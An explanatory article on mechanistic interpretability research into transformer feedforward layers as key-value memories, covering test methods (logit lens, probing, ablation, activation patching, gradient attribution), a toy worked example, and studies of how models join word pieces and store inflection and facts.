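# Feedforward layers in language models as stores of word forms, grammar and facts

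## Feedforward layers, word forms and the tests used on them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models, alternates attention layers with feedforward layers. The feedforward layers contain most of a typical model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and researchers have spent several years trying to work out what those weights store.

A language model should complete "Today I abolish. Yesterday I" with "abolished" and "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The past tense follows a pattern that covers thousands of English verbs and would cover a newly invented one, whereas nobody can work out "Warsaw" from the word "Poland" without having learned it. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traced both answers in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, to feedforward layers,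 which added a vector that turned one word into the other. Grammar and facts may therefore share a mechanism, or only a location in the network. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a stored fact without damaging how the model handles verbs, or to describe what a single unit of the network does.

### From text to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while the tokeniser (the program that cuts up the text) splits rarer ones. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (2026), and other models split words differently. The pieces need not match the meaningful parts of a word. The split affects how a model produces grammatical forms.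 If a tokeniser cuts "walked" into "walk" and "ed", the model forms the past tense by predicting "ed" after "walk". If "walked" is a single token, the model has to pick the whole form from the vocabulary, and nothing in the token marks it as related to "walk".

The model next swaps each token for a vector, a list of *d* numbers (2,880 of them in both gpt-oss models). A stack of transformer blocks then updates the vector at every position in the text. Each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer, and each layer adds its output to the vector it received:

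$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses these equations, which leave out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors. Some models do not follow this order. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model often used in this research, the two layers of a block take the same input and run in parallel.

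Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Since every layer only adds to it, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the layers' outputs, and researchers can examine what each term contributed. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an output matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

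Attention moves information between positions, while a feedforward layer works on one position at a time, with the same weights at each. In "The capital of Poland is", the feedforward layer at the word "is" could use information about Poland to supply "Warsaw" only if attention had already brought it there.

### Inside the feedforward layer

The classic version of the layer has two weight matrices, *K* and *V*, and a simple nonlinear function *f* between them:

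$$\text{FFN}(x) = f(xK)V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The sum on the right has one term for each of the layer's *m* hidden units, or neurons. Neuron *i* has an input vector $k_i$ (a column of *K*) and an output vector $v_i$ (a row of *V*). The layer multiplies the incoming vector *x* by $k_i$ to get a single number, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The function *f* turns this number into the neuron's activation. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer then adds $v_i$, multiplied by the activation, to its output. The letters *k* and *v* stand for "key" and "value", because *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) interprets the layer as a memory. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention. Many papers call the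 feedforward layer an FFN or MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Current models mostly use a gated variant called SwiGLU, which has a third matrix *G*:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xG) \odot xK\big)V$$

Here SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two input vectors, and its activation is the product of two numbers. One consequence is that the activation can have either sign, so the same neuron can add its output vector on one text and subtract it on another, which a ReLU neuron cannot do. (The naming is a mess. Zhang and colleagues give the name "gate" to the matrix inside SiLU, while Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, give it to the one outside.)

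The usual statement that feedforward layers hold two thirds of a transformer's weights comes from counting weights at the common setting *m* = 4*d*. *K* and *V* then have 4*d*² weights each, or 8*d*² together, and the four attention matrices have *d*² each, or 4*d*² together. The count leaves out the token vectors and the output matrix.

In some recent models the share is much higher. Each feedforward layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects four of them for each token. By OpenAI's count, the feedforward layers hold 114.71 billion of the model's 116.83 billion weights, or 98 percent. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, they hold 19.12 of 20.91 billion, or 91 percent. Most of these weights are not used for any given token, however. In the larger model, the four selected experts per layer account for roughly 3.6 billion of the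 5.13 billion weights in use, or about 70 percent, which is close to the older figure of two thirds. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the models used in much of the experimental work, have neither gates nor experts.

### Word forms and facts

A suffix is a part attached to the end of a word, such as *-ed*, *-s* or *-ness*. Suffixes are used for inflection, which changes a word's grammatical form (*walk* and *walked*, *key* and *keys*, *tall* and *taller*), and for derivation, which makes a new word (*happy* and *happiness*, *teach* and *teacher*). Suffixes with the same spelling can have different functions. For example, *-er* is inflectional in *taller* but derivational in *teacher*. Similarly, *-s* marks a plural noun in *keys* and a singular verb in *runs*, so a neuron that favours the token "s" could help inflect nouns, verbs or both.

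A word's lexeme, roughly its dictionary entry, stays the same when the word is inflected. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, illustrate the difference between lexeme and inflection with *walk*, *walked*, *jump* and *jumped*. A model could place *walked* near *walk*, because they share a lexeme, or near *jumped*, because they share a tense.

Regular forms follow the general pattern (*abolished*, *keys*), while irregular forms do not (*went*, *sang*, *mice*). Irregular forms are useful test cases because they resemble both grammar and facts. *Went* differs in meaning from *go* just as *walked* does from *walk*, but a learner has to memorise the form, as they would a country's capital.

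Agreement is the requirement that words in a sentence match in some feature, most often number, as in *the key is* and *the keys are*, or *this student* and *these students*. Other words can separate the ones that must match. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with *keys*, even though the nearest noun, *cabinet*, is singular. To choose *are*, a model therefore needs attention to carry the number of *keys* forward, and something else to turn "plural" into the right verb form.

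A factual association links a subject to an object through a relation. In an example from Xia and Kalita (2025), *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, the relation between musicians and their instruments takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" and "Jimi Hendrix" to "guitar". Word forms can be described in the same way, with *walk* as the subject, "past tense of" as the relation and *walked* as the object, so experimenters can test grammar and facts with the same procedure. They often use the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has fifty word pairs for each of forty relations. Ten relations are inflectional, ten derivational, ten encyclopedic (such as countries and their languages) and ten lexicographic (such as opposites, or wholes and their parts).

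Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) point out in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* that the inflectional and derivational relations in BATS are one-to-one, while many of its other relations allow several right answers (a banana can be green or yellow). If a model handles the BATS groups differently, the reason could be the number of right answers rather than their subject matter.

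### Five tests

Some tests only inspect a model's internal values. Others change a value and measure the effect on the output, and only these give direct evidence about causes.

**Vocabulary reading.** This test multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix, as though the model had already finished, to produce a ranking of tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the "logit lens". Applied to the residual stream, it shows the model's provisional prediction after each block. Applied to a neuron's output vector, it lists the tokens that the neuron promotes when it fires. It needs no training and very little compute, but it assumes that vectors in the middle of the network use the same coordinates as those at the end, which Geva and colleagues themselves called naive. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word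 pairs* (2026) mentions that the raw reading is brittle for some models and that the "tuned lens" remedies this by applying a learned correction first. The test also doesn't establish whether a vector affects the answer, since later layers may cancel a vector that reads clearly and can respond to directions that correspond to no token.

**Probing.** The researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to recover a property such as "past tense" from a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. High accuracy can mean that the vectors contain the information in a recoverable form, or that the probe has memorised its training words. To control for memorisation, Li and Subramani trained a second set of probes on random labels and subtracted their accuracy, in a study of 25 models. Linear probes identified English lexemes with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, but the margin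 over the random labels was close to zero. For inflection, the accuracy was 0.9 to 1.0 and the margin stayed at 0.4 to 0.6. This is decent evidence that models represent inflection in an orderly way, but it does not show that they use this representation to choose the next word. Nor does it show that feedforward layers produced the representation, since the residual stream mixes the output of every earlier layer.

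In **ablation**, the experimenter removes a component, or replaces its output with zero or an average, and measures what the model can no longer do. If the model fails at past tenses but still does everything else, the component was necessary for past tenses in that setting. It is easy to neglect testing the other abilities. In GPT-2, the first feedforward layer strongly affects the output whatever the task, so damage from removing it is little evidence about any particular skill. Zeroing an output may also put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use, and this disturbance may cause the errors. If ablation has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because another component may supply the same information. A layer can also be necessary without storing a fact, if it only passes the fact along.

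**Activation patching.** This test copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the output of one component by the value saved from the first.

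If the third run moves the answer towards "Paris", the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that both ask about location. To test agreement, one would swap *key* and *keys* in the same way.

The results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Instead of swapping the name, the experimenter can add random noise to the subject's token vectors. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of the feedforward layers peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped names, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal range, and they recommend swapping names. They also recommend measuring the difference between the logits of the two answers, because the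 probability of the right answer can hide components that work against it.

**Gradient attribution.** Patching needs a separate run for every component, and the fairly small model that Geva and colleagues studied already has 65,536 neurons. Gradients offer a cheap estimate. Let *M*(*a*) be the score of the answer when a component has the value *a*, and let δ be the change that patching would make. Patching measures the left-hand side below, and gradient attribution computes the right-hand side:

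$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components. The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, although it is nonlinear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error arises in the layers after the component, so inspecting the component reveals almost nothing about the error. They propose checking the ratio of the leading error term to the estimate. When this ratio is close to 1, the estimate can be wrong in size or even in sign.

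Integrated gradients, a more careful method, averages the gradient over a series of steps between a baseline value and the actual one. It reduces the error but takes more computation. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days of GPU time per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters. Researchers often use gradients to shortlist components and then test those by patching or ablation, so a neuron identified only by gradients is still a candidate.

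## Feedforward layers read as key-value memories

Each neuron in a feedforward layer adds its value vector to the layer's output, scaled by how well the input matches its key. Anyone with the weights can therefore work out how a single neuron affects the score of a single word.

Write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron *i*, and $u_w$ for the vector that the output matrix holds for the word *w*. If no further layers follow, and leaving normalisation aside, the score of *w* after the layer is

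$$u_w \cdot x^{\text{next}} = u_w \cdot x + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \,(u_w \cdot v_i)$$

The number $u_w \cdot v_i$ is fixed after training, and only $a_i$ depends on the text. A ReLU neuron therefore always raises and lowers the scores of the same words in the same proportions. The size of the effect varies and is often zero.

### A layer with three neurons

As an example, a toy layer has vectors of length three and a vocabulary of four words. The word vectors are (2, 2, 0) for *walked*, (3, −1, 0) for *walks*, (−1, 3, 0) for *went* and (0, 0, 3) for *Warsaw*. The incoming vector is *x* = (2, 0, 1). These numbers are invented, and in a real model a coordinate rarely has a single clear meaning.

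| Neuron | Key | Value | Match with *x* | Activation (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | −1 | 0 |

The value of neuron 1 favours past forms, that of neuron 2 favours forms of *walk*, and that of neuron 3 favours *Warsaw*. Multiplying each value by its activation and then by the word vectors gives the change in every score:

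| | walked | walks | went | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the layer | 4 | 6 | −2 | 3 |
| Neuron 1 | +4 | −2 | +6 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | +2 | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score after the layer | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

After softmax, the probability of *walks* falls from 84 percent to 5 percent, and that of *walked* rises from 11 percent to 95 percent. The top word is *went* for neuron 1 and *walks* for neuron 2, but *walked* ends up most probable because both active neurons raise its score. *Warsaw* falls from 4 percent to under 0.1 percent, even though no neuron lowered its score, because the probabilities must sum to one.

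### Where the comparison with memory came from

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, pointed out in an appendix to one version of the paper that a feedforward layer and an attention layer have nearly the same formula. Attention compares a query vector with a set of keys, turns the matches into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of the corresponding values. A feedforward layer does much the same with ReLU in place of softmax, but its keys and values are trained weights rather than vectors computed from the text.

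They tested the idea on translation by replacing every feedforward layer with attention over trained keys and values, keeping the number of weights the same. On BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human ones, the original model got 25.8 and two versions of the replacement got 25.5 and 25.9. Training took 16 hours with the replacement, compared with 12 for the original.

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, merged the two kinds of layer. They removed the feedforward layers and gave each attention layer an extra set of trained keys and values, which stay the same whatever the text. On a benchmark of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their large model matched an earlier transformer with 114 million weights instead of 209 million. Without the extra keys and values it did poorly. They also tried an ordinary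 transformer with softmax simply swapped in for ReLU, and it did worse than the merged design. (That version had 24 layers where the merged model had 36, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softmax.)

So a network does not need the usual feedforward layer if it has trained keys and values elsewhere. Geva and colleagues remarked that the merged design reveals little about what the layers of an ordinary transformer store.

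The formula can't settle that either. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, revived a result from the 1960s which implies that every linear layer trained by gradient descent is exactly equivalent to a key-value memory. Each training example adds to the weight matrix the product of an input $x_t$ and an error signal $e_t$, so the finished layer computes

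$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t} (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. The training inputs act as keys and the error signals as values. This applies just as well to the linear maps inside attention, and there are other ways to split the same matrix into keys and values. Feedforward neurons are a less arbitrary choice, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately and so ties a particular key to a particular value. But that is still a fact about the arithmetic. Whether the keys match patterns that a person would recognise, and whether the values favour words that fit those patterns, are empirical questions.

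### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million weights, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 neurons at random, ten from each layer. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every opening fragment of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 fragments with the highest activation. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 fragments shared. They labelled a pattern "shallow" if it concerned recurring wording and "semantic" if it concerned a recurring topic.

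They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, 65 to 80 percent of the fragments fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where the fragments often shared their last word. Semantic patterns became more common in layers 10 to 16.

| Layer | Pattern | Label | A fragment that triggers the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | shallow | "he came off the substitutes" |
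| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | both | "attacked the Australian base" |
| 10 | A "part of" relation | semantic | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | semantic | "in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | Television shows | semantic | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

Many of these patterns have nothing to do with facts. For one neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 fragments end in the word "press", either as a verb ("requires players to press") or as a noun ("bad press"). Only four relate to news. Even the patterns labelled "semantic" include time ranges and "part of" phrases, which are very different from a stored link between Canada and Ottawa. The original account described a memory for patterns in text, and wording was a large part of that.

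A second test supports the division between lower and upper layers without relying on annotators. Geva and colleagues took 1,600 neurons, removed one word from each of their top 50 fragments, and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last word changed the activation more than removing the first, but less so in the upper layers, as expected if neurons there depend less on the exact ending.

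The annotation is weaker evidence than it appears. Only one person labelled each neuron, and the team argued that three matching fragments would be unlikely by chance but did not report checking this by labelling randomly chosen fragments. A bigger problem is that 25 fragments from a training set of over 100 million words show only what activates a neuron most strongly. In the same model, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical text, so the average neuron fires on a sizeable share of all texts. The "press" neuron could well be active on many texts that don't contain "press", which nobody labelled.

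### From patterns to next words

If the layer works as a memory for predicting text, a neuron's value should favour the words that tend to follow its pattern. Geva and colleagues tested this with vocabulary reading. For each neuron, they compared the top token of its value with the word that came next in the fragment that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random guess.

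That baseline is very low because it assumes a random guess from around 270,000 equally likely tokens, and guessing "the" every time would do far better. The result is still hard to dismiss because the correct word also ranked higher among the value's tokens in upper layers than in lower ones. But even in the best layers, more than 96 percent of neurons had a top token that was not the next word.

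Some values matched the next token much better. Of the 100 values that put the most probability on a single token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and for 46, the top token followed at least one of the neuron's top 50 fragments. One value's top token was "part", which came next in 92 percent of its fragments (such as "owing in large"). Another's was "line", which came next in 84 percent (such as "one ship of the"). A third value's top token, "jail", came next in only 4 percent.

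A single neuron seldom determines the layer's prediction, however. On 4,000 texts that the model had not seen in training, hundreds of neurons per layer were active at once. In every layer, the top token of the summed output differed from every individual neuron's top token in at least 68 percent of cases, as with *walked* in the toy example. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common function word such as "the" or "of" in 60 percent of cases, and the text was shorter than five tokens in 43 percent. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store the most common patterns, while all others require a combination of neurons. This complicates the later search for "knowledge neurons", single neurons responsible for a given fact, although a few neurons could still change which of two close candidates ranks first.

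Layers combine in a similar way. For about a third of the texts, the top token in the residual stream already matched the model's final answer after the bottom few layers. Most feedforward layers left the top token unchanged, even when their own output ranked a different one first. When the top token changed, it usually became a third token and rarely the one that the feedforward layer ranked first. The team inspected 100 such changes in the last layer. In 66, the new word was unrelated to the old one ("people" became "same"), and in 34 it was related ("later" became "earlier").

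### Values as lists of related words

The low match rate in the lower layers could mean that values there hold nothing readable, or that they hold something other than the next word. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to look for patterns in each value's top 30 tokens, without comparing them with the next word. A pattern counted as a concept if at least four tokens shared it. The sample was again ten neurons per layer, from the same Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer version of GPT-2.

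| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole output of a layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

(The first and last rows leave out concepts made up of function words and punctuation.)

These are shares of tokens, so they don't mean that 55 percent of neurons have a clear concept. The random vectors in the Wikipedia model scored as high as they did only because its vocabulary is full of names, which counted as a separate concept. Annotators found no topics or grammatical classes in these vectors. The actual value vectors had readable tokens in every layer.

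Most of the concepts were topics, but some were grammatical. Three of the paper's six examples are classes of word: relative words such as "which" and "whose", pronouns, and adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly". The others are units of measurement, food and drink, and groups of people.

The last row of the table matters for the memory account because later layers receive only the combined output, not the separate values. If we exclude function words and punctuation, that output is about as readable as a random vector. Reading neurons one at a time gives clearer labels, but those labels describe the separate values better than the combined output.

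GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before using it, so reading values without this normalisation could give misleading results. The same paper tested this by reading every value with and without normalisation. The two lists of 30 tokens overlapped by 64.5 percent on average, while random vectors had roughly zero overlap with the real values.

### Promotion or elimination

A word can become the top-scoring candidate because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other candidates. To find out which, Geva and colleagues (2022) examined the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer of a larger GPT-2 model, using 2,000 texts. They compared words that reached the top position and stayed there with words that lost it.

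When a word took the lead in GPT-2, the largest increase from any of the ten neurons averaged 8.5 and the largest decrease averaged 4.9. When a word lost the lead, these averages were 4.0 and 3.6, and the mean of all ten effects was close to zero. The Wikipedia model showed a similar but smaller contrast. The researchers concluded that feedforward layers work mainly by promoting words, and that a word loses the lead because others overtake it. The last few layers were an exception, with strong negative effects on the leading word. Under 2 percent of the neurons in each model accounted for these extreme effects.

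The evidence for promotion has two weaknesses. First, the ten neurons typically made up only about 5 percent of a layer's total contribution by size, and the many small effects of the other neurons could add up to a different result. Second, the sign of a score change doesn't determine whether a word becomes more likely, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A neuron that added 5 to every word's score would leave the probabilities unchanged. In the toy layer, neuron 2 adds 2 to *walked*, but acting alone it would cut that word's probability from 11 to 5 percent, because it adds 3 to *walks*.

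A model in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) also illustrates that whether a memory promotes or suppresses words depends partly on where zero is set. Wang and Sato set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand, with one feedforward neuron per vocabulary word. Each neuron's key detects its word, and its value holds the logarithm of the probability of every possible next word. These logarithms are never positive, so Wang and Sato describe the stored knowledge as purely suppressing. But adding the same large enough constant to all of a neuron's logarithms would make them positive without changing any prediction.

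### Two applications

Geva and colleagues also searched GPT-2 for values whose top tokens were words such as "thank", "safe" and "peaceful", chose ten by hand in under five minutes, and fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

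They also tried ten values drawn at random from those whose top tokens an automatic grader rated harmless. With these the share fell only to 52.7 percent, so most of the reduction came from the content of the hand-picked values. This is good evidence that a value affects the output roughly as its token list suggests. But the experiment forced these neurons on regardless of the text, so it isn't evidence that the model normally uses them to keep its language civil.

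The other application was to stop the computation early once the prediction had settled. A rule based on which groups of neurons dominated each layer of the Wikipedia model skipped 20 percent of the layers and matched the full model's answer in 94.1 percent of cases. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream did about equally well, skipping 18.8 percent of the layers and matching the answer in 94.4 percent of cases. The dominant neurons reflect how far a prediction has progressed, but looking at neurons separately gave little advantage for this purpose.

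### Where the analogy is loose

In a memory that uses softmax, the weights sum to one, so a strong match with one key reduces the weight on the others, and the output is a weighted average of the values. A feedforward layer instead adds up the values, each weighted by its own key's match, so a second match doesn't weaken the first. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) notes that ReLU lets many keys contribute substantially at once. If no key matches, the layer adds only a constant.

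Negative activations are a more serious problem. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that gives small negative outputs for negative inputs. Geva and colleagues found that some of the ten largest contributions in GPT-2 came from neurons with negative activations. Such a neuron lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its list and raises the scores of those at the bottom.

This happens on a larger scale in gated models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the families that use SwiGLU, whose neurons have two keys each. According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), the activation is strongly negative when the match inside SiLU is strongly positive and the other match is strongly negative. SiLU also lets slightly negative matches through, and the study found neurons for which this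 makes a clear difference. A gated neuron's most positive and most negative activations may therefore come from very different texts. The original procedure collected only the highest activations, so it would miss the texts that produce the most negative ones. Ye and colleagues nevertheless rate feedforward neurons as nearly as interpretable as features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into readable parts.

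At least some of the neglected negative inputs to the activation function matter for grammar. ReLU turns all of these inputs into zero, but smooth activation functions preserve some of the signal. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) removed the negative inputs from a small group of neurons in models with smooth activation functions and left the positive ones alone. This damaged the models' grammar and general predictions far more than the same change did in randomly chosen neurons. The researchers trace the effect to early layers, where Geva and colleagues had found mostly shallow patterns.

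## Word pieces, fixed phrases and common next words

The lower layers in Geva and colleagues' study mostly recognised wording. A model needs to do this because its tokeniser splits many words into pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) give the example of "unhappiness", which may reach the model as "un", "h" and "appiness". The model has to treat the three pieces as one word before it can use the word's meaning, a process researchers call detokenisation.

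### From pieces to a word

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether a model distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 2 7B splits into two to four pieces, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping endings at the end. A simple classifier told the two apart by comparing the vector at the last piece with those of known examples. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 percent in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece of longer words it reached only 61 percent, so the signal depends on the word being complete and not just on familiar pieces appearing together.

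The team then tested whether the vector identifies the particular word. They split words that normally have their own token (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts") and compared the vector at the last piece with the input vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. This variant of vocabulary reading uses input vectors because the aim is to find the current word rather than the next one. In layer 15, the closest token was the original word in more than 80 percent of cases. When a typing error had caused the split, the figure was about 40 percent.

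Words that the tokenizer normally splits into several tokens have no vector of their own to compare with. The team therefore took the vector from the last piece of each word and inserted it into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the whole word in up to 64 percent of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For about 23 percent of the words, the model failed with vectors from every layer.

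To find out where the whole-word vector comes from, the team read the feedforward layers' outputs in the same way. For 70 percent of words with typing errors, at least one output matched the intended word, usually a few layers before the residual stream did. The team then split words at a suffix, such as "eat" and "ing", and removed the feedforward outputs that matched the whole word. These came from about 5 percent of the layers, or one or two out of 32. The share of words recovered fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect.

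This ablation is partly circular. The team chose which outputs to remove because they read as the word, then used the same reading to measure the effect, so the score would have dropped even if no later layer needed those outputs. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. On prompts such as "The capital of [country] is", with the country's name artificially split, the model answered correctly 88 percent of the time. Removing random feedforward outputs lowered this to 74 percent, and removing those that read as the country's name lowered it to 41 percent. Some feedforward layers therefore contribute to recalling a fact by helping the model recognise its subject, rather than by storing the fact itself.

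### What attention and the feedforward layer each contribute

A feedforward layer processes each word piece separately, so attention has to combine the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues found that in 5,571 two-piece words, the second piece attended strongly to the first in the earliest two or three layers and very little after that. This is consistent with attention combining the pieces in those layers, but attention weights don't establish what information moved.

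Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to separate the two contributions. They split single-token words in two and scored each split by comparing the vector at its second piece, near the end of the network, with that of the unsplit word. The more similar the vectors, the higher the score. They then paired each successful split with a failed one that shared a piece. For each pair, they copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far this moved the result towards the successful word.

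| Shared piece | Example, with similarity to the unsplit word | Patching attention | Patching the feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | "po" + "or" (0.91), "err" + "or" (0.48) | 53% of the gap closed | at most 28% |
| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94), "fo" + "od" (0.51) | 1% | 53% |

These figures are for Llama 2 7B and, apart from the 28 percent, for its second block. If the second piece is the same, any difference between the runs must come through attention. Attention delivers nearly the same vector in both runs if the first piece is the same, so the outcome depends on what the feedforward layer does with that vector and the local piece. The attention effect is also much larger within words than between them. It was 51 percent for split words, while a comparable measure gave 6 percent for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

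Three attention heads (units within the layer that each have their own attention pattern) produced most of attention's effect, but their output was only slightly aligned with the unsplit word's vector. Zeroing the second block's feedforward output at the last piece lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.78, while zeroing feedforward outputs beyond the first few blocks had almost no effect.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, though the depth varied. Models that encode the distance between tokens took one to five layers to close 80 percent of the gap, except for one that took somewhat more. Models with a learned vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2, took five to ten. Longer words also take more layers, because the pieces in the middle pass information along.

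The two teams disagree about how the feedforward layer contributes. Kaplan and colleagues describe an "inner lexicon" from which the layer retrieves words. Busigin and Pinter argue against discrete key-value retrieval, because similarity to the unsplit word changed smoothly when they multiplied the feedforward output by factors between 0 and 4. But rescaling the layer's output changes the similarity smoothly however the layer computed that output, so the result is little evidence for or against retrieval. In any case, Kaplan and colleagues propose a soft lexicon, which combines several vectors to form a word.

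A more serious limitation is that the patching experiments only cover words the tokeniser would normally leave whole. Rare words and names, which it does split, have no single-token version to serve as a target. With artificial splits, Llama 2 recovers "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced" but not from "advance" and "d". In the second case it continues with "raft" or "iet", apparently treating "d" as the start of a new word. A split at the grammatical boundary can therefore be harder for the model than one elsewhere in the word.

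### Recognising a word without grouping its relatives

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) found little grouping of related word forms, such as "walk" and "walked", in the input vectors of language models. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, the five nearest neighbours of "run" are all versions of "run" with different spacing or capitals, and do not include "running", "runner" or "ran". In five other models, the nearest neighbours also tended to be typographic variants.

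Shravan then followed 48 words from six families through the first two blocks of two small models and measured what share of each word's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same family. In a model with ordinary input vectors, the share was 28 percent at the input, 27 percent after the first block and 16 percent after the second. The neighbours of "nation" changed from words such as "world" and "regime" to "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks". In a model whose input vectors are built from the spelling of each token, the share stayed between 22 and 24 percent.

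These results are consistent with word joining, since a model can give "walked" its own recognisable vector without placing it near "walk". They are also consistent with an orderly representation of tense. Nearest neighbours depend on all coordinates, whereas the linear probes of Li and Subramani could detect inflection even if other properties dominated the distances.

The layer-by-layer test is also narrow. Both models have the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, and each was trained on only 2.5 billion tokens. Shravan measured the output of whole blocks, which combines the effects of attention and the feedforward layer, and stopped after the second block. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, models with GPT-2's type of position vectors needed at least five layers to join word pieces, so any grouping that depends on joined words could well appear after the second block.

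### Neurons for single tokens and for phrases

Some neurons respond to a single word. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for them in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations and it fired on at least 95 percent of the occurrences of each of those tokens.

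The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, a small minority of its neurons, since each layer has more than 35,000. Together they covered over 10,000 tokens, and successive layers mostly covered different ones. A typical detector responds to variants of one word, including some inflected forms, so its firing indicates the word but not its grammatical form. For example, one fires on "title", "Title" and "titles", and another on "he", "him" and "himself".

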